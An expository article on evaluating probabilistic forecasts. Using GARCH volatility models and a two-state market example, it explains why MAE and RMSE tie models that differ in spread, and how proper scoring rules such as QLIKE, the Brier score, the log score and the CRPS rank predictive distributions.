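# Scoring probabilistic forecasts: why MAE and RMSE cannot rank predictive distributions, and how to choose between likelihood and CRPS

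## Forecasting a distribution instead of a number

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values that a future quantity might take. A weather service can forecast tomorrow's temperature as 20 degrees, or it can say that 20 is the most likely value and that there is a one in ten chance of less than 17. The single number is a *point forecast*. The full probability distribution, given what the forecaster knows when issuing the forecast, is a *predictive distribution*. Forecasters usually score point forecasts with the mean absolute error (MAE) or the root mean squared error (RMSE). Predictive distributions need other measures, such as the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

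A point forecasting model uses the history of a series to produce one estimate for each future step, while a probabilistic model estimates the distribution of the outcome given that history. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this distinction and adds that anyone who has the distribution can summarise it as a point forecast or an interval. Recovering the distribution from either summary takes extra assumptions. The survey's examples of people who need the distribution include health authorities planning hospital capacity, operators balancing supply and demand on a power grid, and financial risk managers, who care more about the tails than about the expected outcome.

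Suppose a risk manager wants to know how likely a portfolio is to lose more than 5% over the next five days. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a point forecast of daily returns cannot provide that probability, however accurate it is. Even a separate distribution for each of the five days would not be enough, because the probability depends on whether bad days tend to come together. Over a one-day horizon, this dependence between days doesn't matter.

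### The probability terms

Let $Y$ be tomorrow's unknown outcome and $y$ the value observed. The *cumulative distribution function* $F(x)$ is the probability that $Y$ is at most $x$; it rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The *density* $f(x)$ is the slope of $F$, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome lands between them. The density is not itself a probability, so it can exceed 1 where the distribution is very concentrated.

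A *quantile* reverses the cumulative distribution: the 1% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 1% chance of falling below. The 50% quantile is the *median*. The *mean* $\mu$ is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the usual notation for such a weighted average, or expectation, is $E$. The *variance* is the expected squared distance from the mean,

$$\sigma^2 = E\big[(Y-\mu)^2\big],$$

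and its square root $\sigma$, the *standard deviation*, has the same units as the outcome.

The *normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve, needs only a mean and a variance, and $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is its shorthand. So $N(0,9)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Its density is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Because the curve is symmetric, its mean and median coincide. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the mean.

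A *conditional distribution* is the distribution of the outcome given some information. Stock returns in the week after a crash have a wider distribution than returns in a quiet summer, and both differ from the long-run distribution, which pools all weeks. A predictive distribution is an estimate of the conditional distribution.

### Errors, scores and averages

For $T$ forecasts, with point forecast $\hat y_t$ and outcome $y_t$ on day $t$, the two standard error measures are

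$$\text{MAE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t-\hat y_t|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}.$$

Three errors of 1, 1 and 4 give an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.45, because squaring gives the large error more weight. Both formulas use only one number per forecast, so if that number came from a full predictive distribution, the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the score.

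Benchmarks routinely grade models that predict distributions on their point predictions. TabPFN and TabICL are large pretrained models that predict one column of a data table from the others, giving a full conditional distribution for each row. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) observes that the benchmarks TabArena and TALENT grade such models mainly by RMSE and by $R^2$, a rescaled squared error.

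A probabilistic forecast is a distribution, but it has to be graded against a single outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes this as a game. On each occasion $t$, nature picks a true distribution $G_t$, the forecaster issues $F_t$, and the outcome is one random draw from $G_t$. Nobody ever observes $G_t$. A return of −4% may be an ordinary result on a volatile day or a rare one on a quiet day, and we can't tell which from the return alone.

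The remedy is to average. An evaluator chooses a *scoring rule* $S$, a function that turns a predictive distribution and an outcome into a penalty, and computes

$$\bar S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(F_t,y_t).$$

The average penalty still works even if the forecast and the true distribution change every day, because we score each forecast only against its own outcome. MAE is such an average, with the absolute error as the penalty, and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error.

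The outcomes have to be ones that the model has not already seen. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows why with simulated data. He generated 20 observations from a known model whose variance changed with an input variable, and fitted three models to them. On those same 20 observations the true model had the worst mean squared error of the four, 1.43 against 1.19 to 1.25, because the fitted models had adapted to the accidents of the sample. On 2,000 fresh observations the true model came first, with 6.68 against 6.99 to 8.29. (All the errors grew because the fresh data reached into a noisier range.)

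With time series, this *out-of-sample* evaluation also requires that the forecast for a given day use only data from before that day. In their study of bank trading risk, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) re-estimated their volatility model every day on the data available up to that point, then forecast the next day.

### Volatility that changes from day to day

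Daily returns on financial assets are a good test case because their mean is usually close to zero and hard to predict, while their spread is much easier to predict. Large price moves, up or down, tend to follow large ones, and small moves tend to follow small ones. The standard deviation of a return given current information is its *conditional volatility*.

For a long time the main tool for tracking it was a rolling standard deviation, computed over the last 22 trading days or so. Engle, in *GARCH 101*, finds two things unattractive about it: a shock from four weeks ago counts as much as yesterday's, and a shock from five weeks ago counts for nothing. His own ARCH model of 1982 let the data determine the weights. Tim Bollerslev, then a doctoral student working for Engle, programmed the generalised version a few years later, after a visitor asked whether the model could take a broader form.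 Its full name is generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning a variance that is not constant. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), is the one that Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, remembers as performing particularly well from the start:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_t^2+\beta\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance forecast for today, made yesterday, and $\varepsilon_t$ is today's shock, the return minus its expected value. The constants $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the model to past returns. If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the variance tends to revert to a long-run level of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, and the formula is a weighted average of that level, the last forecast and the latest squared shock.

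Engle's illustration is a trader who knows that the long-run standard deviation of the S&P 500 is 1% a day, who forecast 2% for today, and who then saw an unexpected return of 3%. Weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 are typical of daily data, so

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sqrt{0.02\cdot 1^2+0.90\cdot 2^2+0.08\cdot 3^2}=\sqrt{4.34}\approx 2.08 .$$

The big shock raises the variance forecast only a little, and its effect fades slowly. With these weights, the expected gap between the variance and its long-run level shrinks by 2% a day, so about half the gap remains after 34 trading days. If the trader assumes a mean of zero and the simplest shape, a normal distribution, the variance forecast gives a complete predictive distribution for tomorrow, $N(0,\,4.34)$.

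Bollerslev, who invented GARCH(1,1), calls it the "go-to volatility model" for many applied researchers, though neither he nor anyone else takes it as a true description of markets. More elaborate variants have had trouble beating it convincingly out of sample, and *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) still describes GARCH as a standard benchmark for forecasting volatility from recent returns. Its standing is weaker when researchers have intraday prices. They can then add up squared intraday returns to measure each day's volatility almost directly. The dominant benchmark for forecasting this *realized volatility* is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, according to *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

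### Two models of the same returns

A simplified market illustrates the scoring problem. Calm and turbulent days are equally common. Within each state, daily returns, in percent, are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 on calm days and 3 on turbulent days. The forecaster knows the day's state before issuing the forecast.

Model A uses that knowledge. It forecasts $N(0,1)$ on calm days and $N(0,9)$ on turbulent ones, which is exactly right both times. Model B ignores the state and forecasts $N(0,5)$ every day. The 5 is no blunder. By the law of total variance, the long-run variance is the average of the conditional variances plus the variance of the conditional means:

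$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(9)+0=5 .$$

Estimating one variance from a long run of these returns gives Model B. It has the right mean every day and the right variance over the long run, but its long-run shape is slightly wrong. A mixture of calm and turbulent days produces more very small and very large returns than a single normal curve with the same variance. For example, losses of more than 7% occur on about 0.49% of all days, but Model B gives them a probability of 0.09%.

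Gneiting and colleagues use a similar pair in their simulations. Their "ideal" forecaster knows the current state of the atmosphere and issues the true distribution, while their "climatological" forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. In their version, though, the climatological forecast has exactly the right long-run shape. The mean also changes from day to day, so even the RMSE would separate the two forecasters, whereas only the spread changes with Models A and B.

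A risk manager would act very differently on the two models. The usual tool is *value at risk*. The 1% value at risk is the loss that the portfolio has a 1% chance of exceeding the next day, which is the 1% quantile with its sign reversed. For a normal distribution with mean zero, it is 2.33 standard deviations. The table shows the 1% value at risk of a $1 million portfolio under each model, and the largest position the manager could hold if the desk's value at risk may not exceed $50,000.

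| | Model A, calm day | Model A, turbulent day | Model B, every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1% | 3% | 2.24% |
| Probability of losing more than 3% | 0.13% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% value at risk on $1 million | $23,300 | $69,800 | $52,000 |
| Largest position under a $50,000 limit | $2.15 million | $0.72 million | $0.96 million |

With Model A, the manager cuts the position by two-thirds when turbulence arrives and rebuilds it afterwards. With Model B, the manager always holds the same position, which is less than half of what the limit actually allows on calm days and a third too large on turbulent days. The probability of a loss beyond Model B's value at risk is about one in ten million on a calm day and 4.1% on a turbulent day. Over the long run, such losses occur on 2.1% of days instead of the intended 1%, and almost all of them fall in turbulent periods, when losses are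 hardest to bear.

Real banks have been in something like Model B's position. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined the daily value at risk of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Most of the banks estimated it from the past one to five years of market movements, so it changed slowly. Before June 2007, actual losses almost never exceeded it. During the crisis, they exceeded it far more than 1% of the time at every bank, and in clusters. Losses also exceeded limits based on a GARCH forecast of each bank's trading results too often in the crisis, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own limits, and without the clustering. The parallel with Model B is loose, because the banks' figures looked cautious before the crisis partly due to fee income in the reported revenues, and GARCH overreacted to single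 bad days. The banks also knew their current positions, which were not an input to the GARCH model, and their figures predicted the next day's volatility better overall.

Berkowitz and O'Brien had found much the same at six banks around the Russian default of August 1998. In the three months of turmoil, the GARCH-based limits rose by 80 to 250% at four of the five banks whose losses had exceeded their own limits. The banks' own limits changed by between −20% and +30%. Over the whole sample, GARCH gave comparable protection with lower limits on average, which tied up less capital.

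Studies like these judge a forecast mostly by how often losses exceed one quantile, which happens rarely. In a year of 250 trading days, Model A should produce two or three breaches and Model B about five, a difference that chance can easily hide or reverse. Both models also issue a point forecast of zero every day, so they tie on MAE and RMSE. Distinguishing them requires a different measure that can be computed from only the forecasts and the outcomes.

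## What MAE and RMSE measure and what they leave out

A forecaster who has a whole predictive distribution but may issue only one number has to decide which number, and the best choice depends on the error measure. If the outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a point forecast $x$ is

$$E\big[(Y-x)^2\big]=\sigma^2+(\mu-x)^2 .$$

The choice of $x$ doesn't affect $\sigma^2$, and $(\mu-x)^2$ is zero only when $x=\mu$, so the mean is the best point forecast under squared error. It is also the best under RMSE, because taking the square root of the mean squared error doesn't change how forecasts rank.

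For absolute error, imagine raising $x$ by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount if the outcome lies below $x$, which has probability $F(x)$, and shrinks by the same amount if the outcome lies above. The slope of the expected error is therefore

$$F(x)-\big(1-F(x)\big)=2F(x)-1 .$$

This is negative when less than half of the probability lies below $x$ and positive when more than half does, so the expected absolute error is lowest at the median.

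Applied to a predictive distribution $F$, the two penalties are

$$\text{SE}(F,y)=\big(\text{mean}(F)-y\big)^2,\qquad \text{AE}(F,y)=\big|\text{median}(F)-y\big| .$$

Nothing else about $F$ enters either formula. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, classify both as proper but not strictly proper. This means that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, but some wrong forecasts have the same expected penalty. Under squared error, every distribution with the right mean does. Under a strictly proper rule, every wrong forecast has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe strictly proper rules as doing for the whole conditional distribution what squared error does for the conditional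 mean.

### Consistency and elicitability

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the general theory of matching error measures to forecasts. An error measure is *consistent* for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if forecasting the true value of that feature always gives the lowest expected error. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Applying any consistent error measure to the corresponding feature of a predictive distribution gives a proper scoring rule, so both scores above are proper.

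A feature of a distribution is *elicitable* if some error measure is minimized, on average, only by forecasting that feature. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance by itself is not. If two distributions share the value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must share it too. The variance doesn't meet this condition. A forecast certain that the outcome will be 0 and another certain that it will be 2 both have a variance of zero, but a fifty-fifty mixture of them has a variance of 1. So no error measure can reliably reward a forecaster for stating the right variance alone. The variance does become elicitable together with the mean, as Pic and colleagues note.

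Risk managers have run into the same problem. Value at risk is elicitable because it is a quantile, but conditional value at risk, the average loss on days when losses exceed the value at risk, is not. Gneiting points out that this is awkward for a popular risk measure.

### The tie between Models A and B

Because Models A and B both forecast zero every day, the long-run RMSE of each is the square root of the average variance:

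$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(9)}=\sqrt5\approx 2.236 .$$

The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.798\,\sigma$. Both models therefore have an MAE of $0.798\times\tfrac12(1+3)\approx 1.596$.

Models A and B have identical errors every day, not just in these long-run averages. If tomorrow's return is −4%, both have an absolute error of 4, and their errors match for any other return too. Their MAE and RMSE are therefore exactly equal in a test of any length. A third model that forecast $N(0,\,10{,}000)$ every day, a standard deviation of 100%, would also tie with them.

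Skok and Pic (2026), in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, built a weather-like version of this tie. Their observation is a line over 101 locations that sits near 50 and rises to 70 in a single bump. They compared five forecasts, each with a mean of 50 everywhere:

- a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10
- a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20
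- a normal distribution whose standard deviation rises from 5 to 20 along the line
- the mirror image, falling from 20 to 5
- a distribution with two peaks, at 25 and 75

All five forecasts had a mean squared error of 65.07. Their CRPS, which depends on the whole distribution, ranged from 4.39 for the mirror-image forecast, which is wide where the bump is, to 9.94 for the two-peaked forecast.

They then replaced each distribution with an ensemble of 1,000 random draws, since weather services usually issue forecasts in that form. The forecasts no longer tied in squared error, because the average of the draws is never exactly 50. By chance, the two-peaked forecast's average shifted in the direction that reduced its error, so it came first with 61.74, while the others scored between 63.71 and 64.61. It was still last by a wide margin on the CRPS. When probabilistic models differ only slightly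 in RMSE, the gap may therefore be just noise from the simulation that produced their means.

### When a constant beats the true mean

Models A and B tie because their point forecasts are equally good. A different problem arises when the error measure doesn't match the number that the forecaster issues, and Gneiting gives a striking example of it. He simulated 100,000 days of an asset value $Y_t=Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and its variance follows a GARCH(1,1) model:

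$$\sigma_t^2=0.05+0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2+0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

Three forecasters predict $Y_t$. The "statistician" knows the model and issues the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The table shows their average errors, where relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
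|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Best number for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician has the lowest squared error, as the theory implies. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, despite knowing nothing about the day's volatility, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

The reason is that a squared normal variable is very skewed. About 68% of its values fall below its mean, and its median is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. The statistician forecasts the mean, $\sigma_t^2$, which is more than twice the median and has an expected absolute error of $0.968\,\sigma_t^2$. The long-run average of $\sigma_t^2$ is $0.05/(1-0.20-0.75)=1$, which gives the 0.97 in the table. If the pessimist always forecast zero, the error would equal the outcome, which averages 1. Forecasting 0.05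 instead lowers the average error to about 0.96. The statistician's forecast is too high for this measure and the pessimist's is usually too low, but their average errors happen to be almost the same.

The forecaster in the last row of the table knows exactly what the statistician knows, but also learns in advance which error measure will be used. If it is absolute error, this forecaster issues the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, and the average error drops to 0.86. If it is relative error, the best forecast is $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the error measure beforehand or ask for a specific feature, such as the mean, and use a measure consistent for that feature.

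Common practice is less strict. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by average error. Squared error appeared in 21, absolute error in 10 and absolute percentage error in 8, so some papers used more than one measure. Grading the same point forecast by both MAE and RMSE does no harm when the mean and median of the forecast distribution coincide, as they do for Models A and B. The two usually differ for sales, rainfall, insurance claims or squared returns, so a model that issues one number for both measures will be wrong for at least one of them.

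### When a point metric is enough

Sometimes the user needs only the mean. An insurer can calculate the expected total of next year's claims by adding up the expected claims of its customers, and for that purpose a model with the right means and the wrong spread is as good as a perfect one. RMSE is the natural measure here. MAE would favour models that issue medians, and the sum of the medians need not equal the expected total. In Gneiting's simulation, the sum of the daily medians would be less than half of the expected total.

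The user may also need one quantile other than the median. A risk manager who cares only about the 1% value at risk can use the *quantile score*, a version of absolute error that weights outcomes above and below the forecast differently. For the 1% quantile, the penalty is 0.99 for each unit the outcome falls below the forecast quantile and 0.01 for each unit above it. Unlike MAE, this score separates the two models. Model A's expected score is 0.053 and Model B's is 0.077, because their 1% quantiles differ every day even though their medians don't. The score doesn't assess the rest of the distribution.

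RMSE and MAE also have a justification in terms of probability. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability density that it gave to the outcomes that actually occurred, multiplied over all the days. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, starts from a model with independent normal errors and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ every day. The logarithm of its likelihood is

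$$\log L=-T\log\sigma-\frac T2\log(2\pi)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 .$$

If the competing models share one value of $\sigma$, their likelihoods differ only through the sum of squared errors, so the model with the lowest RMSE has the highest likelihood. The ranking is the same if each model uses the constant $\sigma$ that maximizes its likelihood. That $\sigma^2$ equals the model's mean squared error (MSE), so the log-likelihood becomes $-\tfrac T2\big[\log(2\pi\,\text{MSE})+1\big]$, which falls as the MSE rises.

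MAE has the same relation to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Its density is $e^{-|y-\hat y|/b}/(2b)$, where $b$ sets the scale, and the log-likelihood is

$$\log L=-T\log(2b)-\frac1b\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t-\hat y_t| .$$

With a constant $b$, the lowest MAE gives the highest likelihood. Hodson's review traces the debate over MAE and RMSE back more than two centuries. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared errors are optimal when errors are normal, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add in a footnote that absolute errors often work better in practice, because real observations include outliers. According to Hodson, neither measure is better in general, because the right choice depends on how the errors are distributed.

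Both equivalences need a constant scale, which Model A does not assume. When $\sigma$ changes from day to day, the term $\log\sigma$ differs between models and each squared error has its own divisor, so RMSE no longer reproduces the likelihood ranking. We also cannot use RMSE or MAE to decide whether normal or Laplace errors describe the data better. Hodson says we need the full likelihood for that comparison. He grants that the simpler measures are easier to interpret. An RMSE of 2.2%, for example, has the same units as the returns, whereas a likelihood value means nothing until we compare it with another.

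### How a volatility model can lower RMSE anyway

Volatility models sometimes have a better RMSE than their rivals, which can happen because they estimate the mean more accurately. Observations from quiet periods carry more information about the mean than observations from turbulent ones, and a model that estimates how volatility changes over time can give the quiet periods more weight.

Suppose that returns in the simplified market have an unknown constant mean, and that two analysts estimate it from 250 days, half calm and half turbulent. One takes the plain average, which has a variance of $5/250=0.02$. The other gives each calm day nine times the weight of a turbulent day, which reduces the variance to 0.0072. Despite this large improvement in the estimate, the expected RMSE only falls from $\sqrt{5.02}$ to $\sqrt{5.0072}$, or about 0.1%, because each forecast error also contains the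 unpredictable part of the return, whose variance averages 5.

In macroeconomics, where samples are short and models have many coefficients, the gain can matter more. Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models*, forecast GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and short-term interest rates in the United States and the United Kingdom, using the output and inflation figures available at the time of each forecast. They compared several models of volatility, including constant variance, GARCH and *stochastic volatility*, in which the logarithm of the variance changes randomly from quarter to quarter. Stochastic volatility was more accurate than the alternatives "to some degree" for point forecasts and to a greater degree for whole distributions. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which forecasts with regression trees, reports that stochastic volatility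 improved the RMSE of inflation forecasts most clearly in a sparse version of the model.

Volatility can also help predict the mean directly, for instance if output tends to be weak after turbulent quarters. *Macroeconomic forecasting with large stochastic volatility in mean VARs* allows for this by adding volatility to the equation for the mean. On US data, such models generally gave better point forecasts and better predictive distributions than a benchmark in which volatility affected only the variance.

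In all these cases, the lower RMSE is evidence about the mean. A model could achieve it and still be badly wrong about how uncertain the outcome is. In Clark and Ravazzolo's example, a constant-variance model fitted to 1960–2005 would have produced forecasts for 2006 that were probably far too wide, because the economy had become much calmer since the 1980s, while one fitted to 1985–2008 would have produced forecasts for 2009 that were too narrow.

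### Scoring the variance against squared returns

In finance, a standard way to grade volatility forecasts with a point metric is to compare the variance forecast $h$ with the squared return $r^2$. If the mean return is zero, the variance is the expected value of $r^2$, so $r^2$ is an unbiased but noisy measurement of the day's variance, called a *volatility proxy*. The zero-mean assumption also gets around the problem that variance is not elicitable in general, because it makes the variance a mean, which is elicitable.

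For normal returns with true variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the variance forecast is

$$E\big[(r^2-h)^2\big]=2\sigma^4+(\sigma^2-h)^2 .$$

The term $2\sigma^4$ is the noise in the squared return, which no forecaster can avoid. The results for the two models are:

| | Calm days | Turbulent days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A ($h=1$ or $9$) | 2 | 162 | 82 |
| Model B ($h=5$) | 18 | 178 | 98 |

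With this repair, Model A wins, but Model A's score of 82 is all noise because its variance forecasts are perfect. Turbulent days contribute 81 of the 82, because the noise grows with the fourth power of the standard deviation. A few extreme returns can therefore dominate the comparison. In Gneiting's simulation, the parameters of his GARCH model imply a long-run average squared error of about 11.1 for the true conditional variance. His 100,000 simulated days gave 5.07, because much of the long-run average comes from enormous shocks that are too rare to show up reliably even in a sample of that size.

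Many researchers responded by switching to measures that are less sensitive to large values, such as absolute errors, or errors in standard deviations or logarithms. Patton showed in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (2007; *Journal of Econometrics*, 2011) that this can make things worse. For each of nine measures from the literature, he derived the variance forecast with the lowest expected loss. The table gives these forecasts for seven of the measures, as multiples of the true variance. The other two are further versions of absolute error and have the same optimal forecasts as the versions shown. The fat-tailed returns follow Student's *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom, and the last column replaces the squared daily return with the sum of 78 squared five-minute returns.

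| Loss | Normal returns | Fat-tailed returns | Normal, five-minute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $(r^2-h)^2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE, $\log h+r^2/h$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Squared proportional error, $(r^2/h-1)^2$ | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.03 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
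| Absolute proportional error | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.02 |

The 0.45 for absolute error arises because absolute error rewards forecasting the median, as in Gneiting. In the simplified market, a model that always stated 45% of the true variance would beat Model A on absolute error, with 4.29 against 4.84. Losses would exceed a 1% value at risk based on that model on 5.8% of days. Distortions of this size, in both directions, also help explain why applied studies that used several of these measures kept ranking different models first.

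Patton calls a loss *robust* if it ranks any two variance forecasts in the same order, on average, whether we use the true variance or an unbiased proxy. Only squared error and QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, pass among the nine. For squared error, the noise in the proxy adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected loss, so it cancels in comparisons. For QLIKE the reason is even simpler. The proxy enters as $r^2/h$, without a power or a logarithm, so we can replace it with its expected value:

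$$E\Big[\log h+\frac{r^2}{h}\Big]=\log h+\frac{\sigma^2}{h} .$$

The derivative with respect to $h$ is zero at $h=\sigma^2$, whatever the shape of the return distribution. Patton then found the complete class of robust losses, under some technical conditions. The class is infinite, but squared error is the only member that depends just on the difference between proxy and forecast, and QLIKE, up to constants, is the only one that depends just on their ratio.

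QLIKE is also closely related to the log score. If the predictive distribution is normal with mean zero and variance $h$, then minus the logarithm of its density at the observed return is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12\Big(\log h+\frac{r^2}{h}\Big),$$

so QLIKE is twice the log score minus a constant, and the two always give the same ranking of such forecasts. In the simplified market, the average QLIKE is 2.10 for Model A and 2.61 for Model B.

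Better proxies, such as realized volatility, reduce the noise. If volatility is constant within the day, using $m$ intraday returns divides the noise term by $m$. With 78 five-minute returns, Model A's expected squared error would fall from 82 to about 1, and Model B's from 98 to about 17. The gap stays at 16 but is now far larger than the noise. The distortions in the other losses also nearly disappear, as the last column of the table shows. Patton cautions that reliable intraday prices exist only for the most liquid assets, and for most others the choice of loss still matters.

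Even robust losses can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Patton compared a 60-day rolling variance of IBM's returns with the RiskMetrics forecast, which puts a weight of 94% on its own previous value and 6% on the latest squared return. Over 2,500 days up to the end of 2003, RiskMetrics scored better on QLIKE, and the difference was significant at the 5% level with intraday proxies and at the 10% level with daily squared returns. The rolling window scored better on squared error, but not significantly. Robustness ensures that noise in the proxy doesn't change the expected ranking under a given loss, but the forecaster still has to decide which kinds of error to penalise more.

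Scoring the variance also doesn't test the shape of the distribution. On a turbulent day, Model A forecasts $N(0,9)$. Suppose another model forecasts a return of either 3% or −3%, with equal probability and no other possible values. This forecast is absurd, but its variance is also 9, so it would get the same score as Model A on QLIKE and on the squared error of the variance, whatever the return was that day. The 1% value at risk on a $1 million portfolio would be $30,000 under this forecast, compared with $69,800 under Model A's.

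The same limitation applies to the *Dawid–Sebastiani score*, which extends QLIKE to forecasts with a mean $\mu_F$ other than zero:

$$\log\sigma_F^2+\frac{(y-\mu_F)^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

As Pic and colleagues explain, it can distinguish forecasts only by their mean and variance. They also describe an error-spread score that includes skewness, the asymmetry of the distribution. The forecast of ±3% is symmetric, like the normal curve, so it would tie with Model A on that score too.

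## What makes a score fit to rank distributions

To separate Model A from every wrong forecast, including the absurd one of ±3%, an evaluator needs a strictly proper scoring rule.

Formally, let $S(F,G)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $F$ when the outcome comes from $G$. The rule is proper if

$$S(G,G)\le S(F,G)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F=G$. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes $G$ expects to lose by issuing anything else. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

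### The inequality for a single event

Brier's rule applies to events that either happen or don't. Take a loss of more than 3% on a turbulent day, which has a true probability $q$ of 15.9%. The forecaster states a probability $p$, and the *Brier score* is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the loss occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2 .$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero at $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper for this probability. Model A's forecast is 15.9%, and its expected penalty is 0.1335. Model B's forecast is 9.0%, and its expected penalty is 0.0047 higher.

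Replacing the square with an absolute value can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The expected value of $|p-y|$ is $q+p(1-2q)$, which falls as $p$ falls whenever $q$ is below one half. A forecaster who believes 15.9% would do best to state zero. This is because expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which is zero on a turbulent day because such a loss is still less likely than not.

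The Brier score for one event, such as a loss of more than 3%, depends only on the probability forecast for that event. Any forecast that gets this probability right therefore scores the same as the true distribution, even if it is wrong elsewhere. The CRPS avoids this problem by adding up Brier scores over all possible thresholds, and the log score avoids it by using the predicted density. Both are strictly proper for the distributions they are normally used on.

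### Why strictly proper rules detect changing volatility

The definition concerns one distribution, but a volatility model issues a different one every day. Theorem 8 in Waghmare and Ziegel covers this case. Let $X$ be the information available when the forecast is made, and let $F_x$ be the distribution that the forecaster issues when $X=x$. Under a proper rule, the average penalty $E[S(F_X,Y)]$ is lowest when each $F_x$ is the true conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X=x$. Under a strictly proper rule, any other set of forecasts has a higher average penalty, unless it differs from the true distributions only on a set of $x$ values with probability zero. Only strictly proper rules have this property in every such problem.

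In the simplified market, $X$ is the day's state, and the average penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,S\big(F_{\text{calm}},N(0,1)\big)+\tfrac12\,S\big(F_{\text{turb}},N(0,9)\big).$$

The forecaster can choose the two distributions separately, so the best choice minimises each term on its own. Model B uses the same distribution on calm and turbulent days. Its probability of a loss of more than 3% is too high on calm days, which adds 0.0078 to the expected Brier score, and too low on turbulent days, which adds 0.0047. Both additions are positive, so the errors don't cancel even though the probability is right on average.

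The word "strictly" matters because Models A and B both minimise squared error. The theorem also depends on what $X$ contains. If nobody could observe the day's state, the best available forecast would be the long-run distribution, an equal mixture of $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$.

### Entropy and divergence

The two terms in the expected Brier score have counterparts for every proper rule whose expected scores are finite:

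$$S(F,G)=H(G)+d(F,G),\qquad H(G)=S(G,G).$$

The *entropy* $H(G)$ is the expected penalty for forecasting the true distribution $G$. The *divergence* $d(F,G)$, or excess score, is the extra expected penalty for forecasting $F$ instead. For the Brier score these are $q(1-q)$ and $(p-q)^2$. For the log score the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for the CRPS it is the integrated squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions.

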